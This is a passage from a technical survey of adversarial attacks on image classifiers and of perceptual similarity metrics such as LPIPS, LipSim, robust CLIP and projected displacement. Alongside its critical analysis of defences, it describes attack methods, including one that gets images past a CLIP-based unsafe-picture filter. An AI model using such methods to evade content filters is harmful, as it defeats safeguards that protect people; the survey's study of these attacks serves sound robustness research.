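CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 colour values. The ratio was about 3,060 for a standard classifier and about 10 for photographs of a single class. The more robust of the 18 networks tested tended to have lower ratios, but even the lowest averages were around 250. Only a few classes in the most robust networks produced recognisable animals instead of noise. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that robustness requires bringing these ratios down to human levels.

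The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. It uses photographs to represent the images that people would accept, but people also recognise a cat under faint noise of any pattern, so the human set is larger than a collection of photographs. The network's samples also began as noise, and the search stopped as soon as confidence passed 90%, so the samples kept much of the noise's variety. The link with robustness is also partly expected, because a robust network changes its answer only after larger changes to the image, which leave less of the original noise.

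The finding that networks confidently label noise does not depend on the ratio. It matters for metrics because it extends to CLIP, one of the networks inside DreamSim. Salvatore and colleagues found noise images that matched the text "a photo of a bedroom" much more closely than photographs usually match such prompts. They also found noise images that matched a meaningless string of letters about as closely. They compared images with text, so the experiment does not measure errors in DreamSim's distances between images.

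Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, started from recognisable pictures instead. His attack changes an image by at least a set L2 distance while keeping the classifier's prediction correct. On CIFAR-10, the classifier kept its label with almost full confidence even at a distance of 16. Five volunteers identified 85% of unaltered images but only 8% of images altered by that distance, for which they usually chose "cannot tell".

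The 8% rests on 12 judgments, but a drop this large is unlikely to be chance. Adversarial training didn't help, since a classifier with 45% accuracy under PGD also kept its label every time. The error is less clear than with the digits, because people couldn't name these images but read the altered digits as different numbers.

Borji also tested whether feature distances could reveal the problem, using a detector that measured how far each image's features lay from those of ordinary images in its class. It flagged every altered image. He then added that distance to the loss the attack minimises. Detection fell to zero, while the classifier kept its label at least 99% of the time and the L2 change stayed at about 12. In the pilot, people had recognised only 9% of images with changes of that size, though they didn't judge the new versions. This detector compares an image with a whole class,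 whereas LPIPS compares it with its original, but the result still shows that a small feature distance can mean very little once an attacker optimises for it.

### Making two measures disagree

Vision researchers had already used optimisation to expose such faults. In 2008, Zhou Wang and Eero Simoncelli introduced maximum differentiation competition, a method for comparing two perceptual metrics that Laidlaw and colleagues describe as related to their own attacks. It works as follows:

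1. Distort a picture and record its score under metrics A and B.
2. Hold A's score fixed and search for the images that B scores highest and lowest.
3. Hold B's score fixed and do the same with A.
4. Show people each pair and ask which image looks better.

Suppose an image has two pixels. Metric A is the ordinary L2 distance, and metric B multiplies changes to the first pixel by 2 and changes to the second by 0.5 before taking the L2 length. Changing either pixel by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.1 under A, but under B the distance is 0.2 for the first pixel and 0.05 for the second. B is wrong if people find these two changes equally visible, and A is wrong if they find one much more visible. A second test fixes the distance under B at 0.1, which allows a change of 0.05 to the first pixel or 0.2 to the second. B fails this test if people notice one of these changes far more easily than the other.

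The search picks the pairs of images on which the metrics disagree most, so a few pairs can reveal a fault that thousands of ordinary comparisons miss. A dataset such as BAPPS contains few such pairs. A metric can pass this test and still be wrong, since the rival metric may have the same fault.

An attack under a perceptual limit works in much the same way, with the classifier in place of the second metric. It keeps the learned distance small while pushing the classifier towards a different answer. If it succeeds, the classifier, the metric or both differ from human judgment, and someone has to look at the image to tell which.

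### Checks from outside the metric

Using one fixed metric for every classifier, as Laidlaw and colleagues do with AlexNet, avoids the problems of self-bounding, but the allowed set can still be wrong. A classifier might also adapt to AlexNet's errors if AlexNet set the limit during training. There is little sign of this on ImageNet-100, where AlexNet-bounded PAT scored 1.6% under LPA and self-bounded PAT scored 2.4%, though both scores are too close to zero for the comparison to be very informative.

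PAT's results on attacks defined without the metric show that training with a flawed metric can still be useful. Such attacks can also help detect overestimated robustness. If LPIPS excluded many harmful changes, L2 and StAdv attacks should fool a classifier on images where LPA fails. Laidlaw and colleagues found few such images on ImageNet-100. This is reassuring, but LPA may have fooled the classifier on the same images with different, perhaps more visible, changes. On CIFAR-10, the average AlexNet distance of the test attacks was more than twice the limit for LPA. If the same AlexNet measured both, the limit excluded many of the test images. Nobody tested whether people could see those changes, so it is unclear how many the limit should have allowed.

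Human checks can show which errors affect individual results. For each successful attack, viewers should say whether the altered image looks different from the original and, separately, what it shows. Suppose an attack changes a classifier's answer on 60 of 100 images. Viewers see no difference in 35 of them, notice a change but keep the original label in 20, and agree with the new answer in 5. The raw robustness score is 40%. If the threat model requires only that the label stay the same, the corrected score is 45%. If it requires invisible changes, the corrected score is 65%, though this may be too high because an invisible change might also have worked on some of the other 25 images.

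Such checks apply only to the attack that produced the images, as the visibility gap between PPGD and LPA shows. They also can't reveal overestimation, because an attack that respects the limit never produces the images that the metric wrongly excludes. To find those, researchers have to alter images without using the metric, ask people which changes they can't see, and count how many of those changes fall outside the limit.

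## Hardened metrics, and a threat measure without a neural network

If a threat model is only as reliable as its metric, an obvious remedy is to make the metric harder to fool. Ghildyal and Liu expect more accurate and robust metrics to lead to stronger defences for classifiers. Researchers have tried averaging LPIPS over random versions of the images, training a metric on attacked images, limiting how fast a network's output can change, and using features from adversarially trained networks. Muthukumar and colleagues instead measured the threat of a change without a neural network.

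### Averaging over random versions: E-LPIPS

E-LPIPS compares many altered versions of the two images instead of one. Kettunen and colleagues draw a random transformation T, apply it to both images and compute LPIPS on the results. The metric is the average over all transformations:

d_E(x, x̂) = average of d(T(x), T(x̂)).

Each transformation combines a shift of up to 7 pixels, random flips, a possible swap of the horizontal and vertical axes, a reordering of the colour channels, a separate darkening of each channel, and a reduction in size by a factor of one to eight. To succeed, an attack needs a single change to the pixels that works under most transformations. If it lowers the distance to 0.02 on the original pair but the distance stays at 0.3 under three other transformations, the average of the four is still 0.23.

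Kettunen and colleagues also changed the network. E-LPIPS switches off 1% of activations at random. It replaces max pooling, which passes on only the largest activation in each small window, because an attacker can alter the other activations without affecting later layers. It also compares the raw colours and all convolutional layers, so the metric includes a weighted L2 distance.

They then repeated the attack that pulls an image towards an unrelated photograph while keeping its distance from the source small under the metric. The table shows how far the image moved in L2 distance as they added each change, as a multiple of the L2 distance from the source to a slightly noisy copy.

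| Version of the metric | Distance moved |
|---|---|
| LPIPS (VGG) | 16.3 |
| With all layers and average pooling | 14.5 |
| With shifts, rotations and axis swaps | 10.8 |
| With colour changes | 6.3 |
| With several image sizes | 4.6 |
| With random switching-off (full E-LPIPS) | 3.0 |

The attacker knew the whole procedure and optimised over random samples of the transformations. Similar averaging does not protect classifiers from such an attack. Kettunen and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of features an attack on a metric has to change, but claim no theoretical guarantee.

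E-LPIPS also responds more evenly across directions than LPIPS does. Its response to the steepest direction was about 25,600 times its response to the flattest, compared with 112 million times for LPIPS. The E-LPIPS ratio is approximate because its flattest direction comes from small images and a simplified version of the metric.

E-LPIPS gained this robustness without losing agreement with human judgments. It scored 69.2% on BAPPS, between the VGG and SqueezeNet versions of LPIPS. But the attack that raises the distance could still make a nearly unchanged photograph measure 0.63 times as far from its original as an average unrelated photograph. This is a large error, though much smaller than the 3.12 for VGG LPIPS. Warps made against ordinary LPIPS also reversed about a fifth of E-LPIPS's correct rankings.

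Enforcing a strict limit on E-LPIPS distance would be slow. One evaluation takes about 10% longer than LPIPS, but Kettunen and colleagues recommend averaging at least 300 evaluations for a precise distance. A projection with ten bisection steps would need about 3,000 evaluations per image.

### Training the metric on attacked images: R-LPIPS

*R-LPIPS* applies adversarial training to the step that fits LPIPS to human votes. Let x be the reference patch, x₀ and x₁ its two distorted versions, and h the share of votes for each. G is the small auxiliary network that turns two distances into a predicted vote. Training looks for the channel weights and the auxiliary network that minimise the average of

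max loss(G(d(x, x₀ + δ), d(x, x₁)), h), taken over all δ within a norm limit.

If people voted x₀ closer to the reference than x₁, the attack tries to raise x₀'s distance from the reference, and if they voted for x₁, it tries to lower that distance. The training therefore covers cases where the metric rates x₀ as too far from the reference and cases where it rates x₀ as too close.

The AlexNet inside the metric stays frozen, however. Training can turn down a channel that attacks exploit, but it can't change the patterns to which the channel responds. The improvement is correspondingly small. These are averages over the six BAPPS test sets, with the attack on one of the distorted patches:

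| Metric | Unaltered | L-infinity limit 8/255 | L2 limit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 69.8% | 59.9% | 65.9% |
| R-LPIPS | 69.2% | 62.4% | 67.0% |

The L-infinity attack cost LPIPS 9.9 points and R-LPIPS 6.9, so the training prevented less than a third of the damage.

*R-LPIPS* also reports a more favourable result. The attack that raised nearly all LPIPS distances above 0.5 left R-LPIPS distances far below 0.5, even when it targeted R-LPIPS directly. But the two metrics may have different scales. Halving every channel weight would cut each distance to a quarter without changing any ranking, and the auxiliary network could adapt to the smaller numbers. Showing that R-LPIPS is robust would also require evidence that its distances between photographs that look different stayed large.

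### A network with a speed limit: LipSim

Neither metric offers a guarantee, so a stronger attack might still break it. Ghazanfari and colleagues built LipSim to provide one. It relies on a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast a function's output can change. A network f is 1-Lipschitz if, for any two images,

‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖₂ ≤ ‖x − x̂‖₂.

A pixel change of L2 length 0.1 can then move the features by at most 0.1. If every layer meets the bound, so does the whole network, because no layer can enlarge the difference it receives. LipSim uses 20 convolutional and 7 fully connected layers, all designed to meet the bound for any weights.

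DreamSim's three networks don't satisfy it, so Ghazanfari and colleagues trained LipSim to imitate DreamSim's output on ImageNet photographs, which is called distillation. They then fitted LipSim to the human votes in NIGHTS, training it to separate the distances of the two alternatives by up to 0.5. They used ten times the gap in DreamSim's training because a larger gap is harder for an attacker to close.

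LipSim uses the same cosine distance as DreamSim. It projects the feature vectors onto the unit ball, which shortens vectors longer than one to length one but leaves shorter ones unchanged. The guarantee therefore fails for any vector shorter than one. LipSim gives no answer in that case, though this never happened on NIGHTS.

### From the bound to a certificate

A certificate here is a proof that no change to the reference image up to a stated size can reverse the metric's choice between two alternatives, a and b. Suppose LipSim puts a closer to the reference x. Since all feature vectors have length one, d(x, a) = 1 − f(x)·f(a), and the lead of a over b is

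m(x) = d(x, b) − d(x, a) = f(x)·(f(a) − f(b)).

Now an attacker adds δ to the reference. The lead changes by (f(x + δ) − f(x))·(f(a) − f(b)). A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, and the Lipschitz bound limits the first length to ‖δ‖₂. The lead can therefore shrink by at most ‖δ‖₂ ‖f(a) − f(b)‖₂, and the ranking is safe as long as

‖δ‖₂ < m(x) / ‖f(a) − f(b)‖₂.

For example, let f(x) = (1, 0), f(a) = (0.8, 0.6) and f(b) = (0.6, 0.8). The distances are 0.2 and 0.4, so the lead is 0.2. The vectors f(a) and f(b) are √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.283 apart, which gives a certified radius of 0.2/0.283 = 0.707. An older, more general bound would divide the lead by 2 and certify a radius of only 0.1. The new bound is tighter because it uses the actual distance between f(a) and f(b).

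The certified score is the share of triples on which LipSim agrees with people and provably keeps its choice:

| Gap asked for in training | Unaltered | Radius 36/255 | Radius 72/255 | Radius 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 35.4% | 11.2% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 66.4% | 44.9% | 23.5% |

These radii are small. An L2 radius of 108/255 lets an attacker change 11,664 of a photograph's 150,528 colour values by one brightness level each. In the human study by Laidlaw and colleagues, people rarely noticed L2 changes about eleven times as large. The certificates therefore cover only a small part of the changes that people can't see.

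Attacks lowered scores less than the certificates allow. Auto-PGD lowered the first version's score to 79.8% at an L2 limit of 1 and 61.8% at a limit of 3, where DreamSim scored 0.9%. A later attack by Croce and colleagues reduced it to 46.6% at a limit of 3, although their evaluation gave the first version a slightly higher score on unaltered images. Stronger attacks can't change the certified scores, because those don't depend on an attack.

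Earlier certificates for perceptual metrics relied on randomised smoothing, which evaluates a network on many noisy copies of an image. Ghazanfari and colleagues describe these certificates as slow and very loose. A LipSim certificate needs only the feature vectors of the three images.

### Metrics from hardened CLIP models

Croce and colleagues didn't design a new metric. They took CLIP's image network, continued its training on attacked ImageNet photographs with an L-infinity limit of 4/255, and used the angle between its feature vectors as a distance. They compared two existing ways of doing this. TeCoA uses labels and trains the network to match an attacked photograph with the right caption, such as "A photo of a" followed by the class name. FARE needs no labels. It minimises the average of

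max ‖φ₀(x) − φ(x + δ)‖₂², taken over all δ within the limit,

where φ₀ is the original network and φ the new one. The new network learns to give an attacked photograph the features that the original network gave the clean one.

The table compares the metrics on a common scale. The attacks changed the reference image within an L-infinity limit of 4/255 or an L2 limit of 3. All the CLIP models in the table use ConvNeXt, a convolutional design. The last row adds ordinary fitting to the NIGHTS votes.

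| Metric | NIGHTS | L-infinity | L2 | BAPPS | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% | 72.8% | 7.0% | 12.3% |
| LipSim (gap 0.5) | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% | 73.1% | 7.0% | 12.3% |
| CLIP with FARE | 90.6% | 74.3% | 66.1% | 74.0% | 19.0% | 6.0% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.5% | 74.1% | 26.8% | 15.8% |
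| FARE, fitted to NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% | 81.6% | 74.9% | 30.2% | 20.1% |

(R-LPIPS and LipSim have identical attacked scores on BAPPS, which may be a copying error.)

Adversarial training usually makes a classifier less accurate on unaltered images. It did so for these networks too, but their similarity judgments agreed better with people's on both datasets. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses features that carry little meaning and leaves those that people also use.

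The scores under attack look reliable. Running the attack against the FARE version for 1,000 steps instead of 100 lowered its L2 score on NIGHTS only from 66.1% to 65.6%, and a black-box attack found no further failures. The scores fell to zero when the perturbation limits were large enough, as they should if the attack works properly.

But on BAPPS, even the best metric in the table scored 30%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. (A score near zero is possible only if split votes earn no partial credit, so these figures can't be compared with the 62% that *R-LPIPS* reports under attack.) BAPPS contains distortions of a single patch, which resemble an attacker's changes more closely than the separately generated scenes in NIGHTS do. The high scores on NIGHTS are therefore weaker evidence about a threat model than they appear.

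The hardened networks also held up better in the attack on the unsafe-picture filter. With the FARE version, the filter still flagged 75.0% of unsafe pictures under attack, compared with 4.2% for ordinary CLIP, 26.2% for LipSim and 35.2% for R-LPIPS. It flagged 92.2% of unaltered unsafe pictures, about the same as with ordinary CLIP. Fitting the FARE version to NIGHTS raised the share flagged under attack to 78.8% but lowered the share flagged without an attack to 85.0%, and the filter then recognised fewer safe pictures as safe. Croce and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to the votes.

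### The pixel norm returns

Researchers turned to learned distances to avoid pixel norms, but the hardened metrics still rely on them. R-LPIPS and the robust CLIP models were trained on changes within a norm limit, and LipSim's certificates apply to an L2 ball. Croce and colleagues used L2 attacks to represent kinds of change that their training hadn't covered, but L2 is also a pixel norm. A metric could pass all of these tests and still assign a large distance between an image and a copy shifted by one pixel.

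Here, though, the norm only has to mark out some changes that are safe to ignore, whereas in a threat model it would have to contain every invisible change. A small enough limit does this fairly well. In the study by Laidlaw and colleagues, people rarely noticed L-infinity changes of 4/255 but often noticed those of 8/255, so a metric that learned to ignore the larger changes would ignore many that people can see.

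A Lipschitz bound also protects against only one of the metric's errors. For vectors of length one, the cosine distance is half the squared L2 distance, so LipSim guarantees

d(x, x + δ) ≤ ½‖δ‖₂².

The bound ensures that a small pixel change can't produce a large distance. It doesn't prevent a visible change from having a small distance, which is the worse error for a threat model. For example, a network that gave every image the same features would satisfy the bound, but all its distances would be zero.

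The bound guarantees that a limit of ε allows every image within an L2 distance of √(2ε) from the original. A LipSim limit of 0.02 would allow all L2 changes up to 0.2, so a classifier that withstood every allowed change would also have a guaranteed L2 radius of 0.2. LPIPS offers no usable guarantee of this kind because tiny pixel changes can alter its value so much.

To learn whether a metric assigns small distances to visible changes, researchers have to search for such changes. Besides the filter test, Croce and colleagues started from a nearly uniform grey image and adjusted its pixels until its features matched those of a photograph. With ordinary CLIP, the result looked like noise. With the hardened versions, it showed the right subject, colours and layout, and sometimes even small details such as lettering. This suggests that images with nearly the same features under the hardened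 versions tend to show the same thing.

But different starting points gave slightly shifted or mirrored versions of the photograph. People can see the difference between a picture and its mirror image when they compare them, so a limit based on these features would suit a threat model that requires the label to stay the same better than one that requires the change to be invisible.

### Perceptual attacks and training with a hardened metric

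*R-LPIPS* partly rebuilt the NPTM. It ran PPGD and LPA, limited by R-LPIPS distance, against the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained with PAT. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy with a limit of 0.5 under each metric.

| Classifier | PPGD, LPIPS | LPA, LPIPS | PPGD, R-LPIPS | LPA, R-LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAT, self-bounded | 13.1% | 2.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| PAT, AlexNet-bounded | 26.6% | 9.8% | 4.3% | 0.2% |

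The paper concludes that the new attacks are stronger, but the same limit may not allow the same changes under both metrics. If R-LPIPS generally gives smaller distances, a limit of 0.5 lets the attacker change the image more, which alone would lower accuracy. The paper shows examples and describes the changes as invisible, but it doesn't report a study with viewers. A fair comparison would set each metric's limit so that people notice the changes equally often.

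*R-LPIPS* leaves R-PAT, which would train a classifier on these attacks, to future work. Nobody seems to have published results for it since, or for PAT with LipSim or a robust CLIP metric. This is unfortunate because the experiment is straightforward. It would use PAT's training procedure with a different distance and a newly calibrated limit, and test the classifier on the same warps, recolourings and pixel attacks.

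Hardened distances have also been used to explain classifiers' decisions. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses features from adversarially trained networks to look for meaningful image changes that would alter a classifier's answer. But hardened distances have not replaced the older metrics for evaluating attacks. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) cites R-LPIPS as a reason not to rely on any single perceptual model, then reports nine other measures, including ordinary LPIPS and DISTS.

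### Projected displacement

Muthukumar and colleagues use no neural network in their threat measure, which avoids the problem of a fragile network. The measure, projected displacement (PD), scores a change by how far it moves the image towards training images of other classes. It is meant to track the danger that the true label changes, not how visible the change is.

Let x be an image, δ a change, and x̃ a training image with a different label. The direction from x to x̃ is u = (x̃ − x)/‖x̃ − x‖₂. Moving far enough along u turns the picture into something else, so the paper calls it an unsafe direction. The score is

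d(x, δ) = max over x̃ of max(δ·u, 0) / (β‖x̃ − x‖₂).

The dot product δ·u is how far the change moves in the unsafe direction. Dividing by β‖x̃ − x‖₂ expresses it as a fraction of the distance at which the label is assumed to change. With the default β = 1/2, moving halfway to another class's image gives a score of at least 1.

Suppose images have two pixel values, the original is (0, 0), and images of other classes lie at (4, 0) and (0, 8). The divisors are 2 and 4. These three changes all have an L2 length of 3.16:

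- (3, 1) scores 3/2 = 1.5, because it points mostly at the nearer image.
- (1, 3) scores 3/4 = 0.75.
- (−3, −1) scores 0, because it moves away from both.

So the score depends on direction as well as size, and it can also differ from one original to another.

With a limit of 1, the allowed set in this example contains every change whose first value is at most 2 and whose second is at most 4. Each unsafe direction adds one flat boundary, and the allowed set is the region on the near side of all of them. This region is convex, unlike a neural metric's allowed set, so an attack can project onto it exactly. In the example, projecting (3, 1) gives (2, 1), the nearest allowed change. A quicker method divides the whole change by its score and gives (2, 0.67).

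### How many images, and how far

If the measure were computed from the true label of every possible image, it would divide by the exact distance to the class boundary, so any change that altered the true label would score above 1. A classifier that is always right could then never fail a test with a limit of 1. But computing this version would require a perfect classifier, which nobody has.

The practical version uses k representative training images from each class, chosen so that every training image in the class is fairly close to one of them. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025), a longer version of the paper, explains the defaults of k = 50 and β = 1/2. On ImageNet, k had to be at least 20 before every change from one training image to another of a different class scored above 1. The available computers could handle k up to 50, and that value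 also separated safe from unsafe changes well on validation images. With β = 1, a blend of two such images that was almost entirely the second would still score below 1, so Muthukumar and colleagues chose 1/2 as a rule of thumb.

The rule makes mistakes in both directions. On the rose hip photograph, a limit of 1 would correctly allow the noise (0.82) and the colour shift (0.38) and forbid the change to a different subject (3.16). But it would also forbid the motion blur (1.30), although the fruit is still recognisable.

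The formula also leads to the opposite mistake. Since δ·u can't exceed ‖δ‖₂, a change can't score above 1 if its L2 length is less than half the distance to the nearest sampled image of another class. With colour values from 0 to 1, the goldfinch-to-pineapple edit by Tramèr and colleagues has an L2 length of 19, so a limit of 1 would allow it unless a sampled image of another class lay within 38 of the original. On a 224 × 224 photograph, a distance of 38 is a typical difference of 25 brightness levels per colour value, and unrelated photographs usually differ by more.

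PD also has blind directions. With 50 images from each of the 999 other classes, it measures changes along at most 49,950 directions in a space of 150,528 colour values. Changes at right angles to all of these directions score exactly zero at any size, and they form a subspace of at least 100,578 dimensions. A different sample of training images would give different blind directions.

### The comparison with DreamSim

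Muthukumar and colleagues tested whether PD, DreamSim and pixel norms can distinguish harmless damage from a change in a photograph's subject. For harmless changes, they applied 30 types of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five strengths each, to each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs. For unsafe changes, they replaced one photograph with another of a different class.

Many of the corruptions had L-infinity norms as large as those of the unsafe changes, so no L-infinity limit could separate the two groups. Both PD and DreamSim had limits that excluded the unsafe changes and allowed most of the corruptions. The two metrics differed mainly on some kinds of blur and noise, which scored low on PD and high on DreamSim. The researchers looked at these images and judged that people could still tell what was in them, which favours PD if the label is what matters. Severe weather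 and digital effects scored high on both metrics.

PD achieved this without a pretrained network or human similarity votes. That could make it valuable for specialised images, such as medical scans, where votes would be hard to collect. It can also use extra information about the task. One variant counts only the pixels of the main object, which reduced the score of a change to the background from 1.4 to 0. Another gives higher scores to moves towards similar classes, so a classifier is penalised less for confusing two breeds of hound than for confusing a hound with a fire truck.

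The test was easy, though. Swapping in a whole new photograph is the most extreme way to change a label, and the comparison used average scores for each corruption. Nobody searched for label-changing edits with a low PD score, the kind of search that exposed the faults in LPIPS and DreamSim.

### Accuracy with the added limit

Finally, Muthukumar and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench under an L-infinity limit of 16/255, with and without a PD limit.

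| Classifier | L-infinity only | L-infinity and PD |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 25% | 32% |
| Swin-B | 12% | 21% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 10% | 19% |
| ConvNeXt-B-ConvStem | 9% | 19% |
| ViT-S-ConvStem | 5% | 13% |
| XCiT-L12 | 4% | 17% |

They interpret the higher accuracy as a sign that PD removes unsafe changes from the test. But they set the PD limit at 16/255 too, or about 0.06, far below the 1 that their theory suggests. With β = 1/2, this limit rules out moving an image more than about 3% of the way towards any sampled image of another class. An image moved only 3% of the way almost always keeps its label, so most of the changes the limit removed were probably harmless.

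A limit of 1 would probably have made almost no difference. On a 224 × 224 photograph, an L-infinity change of 16/255 has an L2 length of at most 24.3, so it could reach a score of 1 only if a sampled image of another class lay within 48.7 of the original.

The attack was also weaker than it could have been, because Muthukumar and colleagues ran AutoAttack under the L-infinity limit alone and then projected the results onto the PD limit. A projected image may no longer fool the classifier even if other images within both limits would. The researchers acknowledge that an adapted attack would often give lower accuracy. ConvNeXt-L's true accuracy under both limits is therefore at most 32%, and it could be as low as its accuracy under the L-infinity limit alone.

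## Unrestricted and semantic attacks

Every threat model so far has measured how far an altered image is from an original, but an unrestricted attack has no distance limit. The attacker may change a picture as visibly as they like, or make a new one, as long as people still agree on what it shows. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an attacker who replaces a stop sign instead of putting stickers on it. The new sign can have a different font or size, and it is dangerous if drivers read "stop" but the classifier returns a different label.

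Let o(x) be the label people give to an image x, defined for every image that looks realistic to them. An unrestricted adversarial example is then any image for which

F(x) ≠ o(x).

The formula contains no original image, distance or limit. It covers ordinary adversarial examples, provided people would still give them the original label, as well as ordinary mistakes. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) counts an unaltered photograph that the classifier gets wrong as an adversarial example with no perturbation. Under this rule, the roughly one quarter of ImageNet photographs that a standard ResNet-50 mislabels are adversarial examples without any attack.

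Researchers could usually assume that an image altered within a small norm limit kept its true label, but without a limit, people have to look at the images to check.

### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, turned the definition into a proposal for a contest. Defenders submit a program that must answer "bird" or "bicycle" or abstain, and attackers look for a confident mistake. The main rules are these:

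- Defenders publish their code and the trained network.
- A defence may abstain on up to 20% of a private set of ordinary photographs and must get the rest right. It may abstain on any other image.
- A new defence must withstand every adversarial image that attackers have already submitted.
- An attacker may submit any image at all. The attack succeeds if all the human judges see one class and the program returns the other.
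- A single success breaks the defence. The first defence to survive 90 days wins half the prize money, and the other half goes to attackers.

At least three people judge each image. They say whether it contains a bird and whether it contains a bicycle, marking each yes or no as "definitely" or "not sure". A judge who answers "definitely" must also be confident that no other judge will say the opposite. The image counts only if everyone answers "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other. The object must also fill at least half the picture, with no part hidden or cut off, and it can't be a toy, painting or sculpture.

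These rules make mistakes hard to dispute, but they exclude many images that a deployed system would have to classify. A defence could win the contest and still mislabel every bird behind a branch. It could also win by abstaining on anything that looks unlike its training photographs. Abstaining is sensible when a person can take over, but it is less useful in a self-driving car, where an attacker who can force the system to abstain might be able to stop the car.

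### Shifting hue and saturation

Hosseini and Poovendran's attack alters an image using only two random numbers. It adds one to every pixel's hue (the position on the colour wheel) and the other to every pixel's saturation (how vivid the colour is), and leaves the value (the largest of the red, green and blue levels) unchanged. For example, a third of a turn around the wheel changes a dull red pixel with levels (200, 100, 100) to a dull green (100, 200, 100). If the classifier still gives the right answer, the attack draws new numbers, up to 1,000 times. It starts by shifting hue alone and allows larger saturation shifts in later attempts, because extreme ones make a picture grey or garish.

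Hosseini and Poovendran tested it on CIFAR-10:

| Classifier | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under colour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ordinary training | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| L-infinity adversarial training | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16, trained on shifted colours | 89.9% | 69.1% |

More than 14% of the images fooled the first classifier after a single random hue shift. Some of this failure is therefore a weakness with unusual colours that can be exposed without a search. Training on shifted colours helped a lot, but Hosseini and Poovendran expect such a classifier to remain vulnerable to other kinds of semantic change.

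They argue that the label survives because people name objects mainly by shape, but they did not test this with viewers. The argument works well for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, such as trucks and frogs, but less well where colour helps to decide the label, since a green lemon looks like a lime. Fixing the value does not fully protect the shape either. Half a turn of the colour wheel changes bright yellow (255, 255, 0) to blue (0, 0, 255). Both have a value of 255, but the blue looks much darker and could disappear against a black background.

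*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) later tested the attack on ImageNet photographs with human raters. Seventy-four people rated images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The colour-shifted images averaged −1.06 and the unaltered photographs 0.92, so people could usually tell that an image had been modified. The researchers did not ask them what the images showed.

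### Recolouring and retexturing

One shift for the whole image turns skies and faces strange colours. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, instead use a network trained to colour black-and-white photographs. The user can guide this network with hints, which are small patches of the true colour at chosen positions. Their attack, cAdv, works as follows:

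1. Remove the colour from the photograph and keep the lightness.
2. Divide the image into eight groups of similarly coloured pixels.
3. Use the network's own uncertainty to find the groups whose colour is least in doubt. A road is nearly always grey, while an umbrella could be anything.
4. Take 50 hints from the four most predictable groups, which holds their colours near the original.
5. Adjust the colours and positions of the hints until the classifier returns the label the attacker wants.

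The colouring attack made a ResNet-50 predict the chosen label for 99.8% of images. An early version, which adjusted the colouring network itself and used no hints, produced unrealistic but informative colours. When it painted a road blue, the classifier mistook a car for a tench, a fish often photographed against blue.

The texture attack, tAdv, borrows texture from a photograph of the target class. It describes texture by multiplying the activations of pairs of channels at each position and summing the products over the image. If a channel that responds to stripes and one that responds to orange are active at the same positions, their sum is large regardless of where in the image those positions are. The attack changes the victim image so that its sums approach those of the texture source, while also pushing the classifier towards the target label. The features come from VGG19, a close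 relative of the VGG16 network used in some versions of LPIPS. tAdv therefore uses learned features to produce the change, whereas a perceptual threat model would use them to limit it.

The tAdv loss has no term that preserves the image's content. Bhattad and colleagues keep the result from looking like a painting by choosing a source photograph whose features are close to those of the image being attacked and by stopping after 14 small steps. With these settings, the attack succeeded on 98.0% of images.

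They also ran studies on Mechanical Turk and report that people found their images more natural than those of other attacks, though people could still have noticed the changes. In the test by Fazlija and colleagues, 61 participants gave cAdv images an average of −1.67, close to the bottom of the scale. However, the classifier under attack was harder to fool than an ordinary one, so the attack may have needed stronger colours.

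*Natural Color Fool (2022)* describes several related methods. ColorFool finds its colour changes by repeated random trials and makes the largest ones in regions where people are less sensitive to colour. Natural Color Fool (NCF) draws colours from a library of realistic ones and refines them with the gradient of a substitute classifier. AdvCam hides a perturbation in a style, such as rust on a traffic sign. Each method relies on a rule about which changes preserve the label, and StAdv's smooth warps and ReColorAdv's colour functions rely on similar rules.

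### Searching a generator for failures

Song and colleagues use a generative adversarial network to create images without starting from a photograph. Its generator g turns a list of random numbers z and a label y into an image. A second network learns to tell these images from real ones, while the generator learns to make images that the second network mistakes for real. In their version, an auxiliary classifier c also checks that each image matches the requested label.

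To find an image of class y that the target classifier F calls t, the attack adjusts z to minimise

−log F(t | g(z, y)) + λ₁ × (how far z strays from a random starting point) − λ₂ log c(y | g(z, y)).

The first term pushes F towards the wrong answer. The second, which is zero for small moves, keeps each search near its own starting point so that the attack doesn't find the same image every time. The third favours images that c still classifies as y. This term has the same weakness as a learned distance, because c is also a network and the search could fool it along with F.

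The first experiment attacked two MNIST classifiers with mathematical guarantees. Song and colleagues made 1,000 images for each digit, all of which fooled the classifier. Five online workers labelled each one, with an extra button for images that showed no clear digit, and the majority decided. (On ordinary MNIST digits, this procedure gave the right label 99.6% of the time.)

| Classifier under attack | Images people labelled as intended | For the digit 1 | Most that changes within 0.1 could achieve |
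|---|---|---|---|
| First certified defence | 86.6% | 48.3% | 35.0% |
| Second certified defence | 88.8% | 57.3% | 5.8% |

The last column comes from the guarantees, which cover only pixel changes of up to 0.1. The attack didn't violate them, because its images need not be close to any real digit. People have to check the images because the term meant to preserve the label can fail. About half of the supposed 1s that fooled the classifiers did not look like a 1 to most of the workers.

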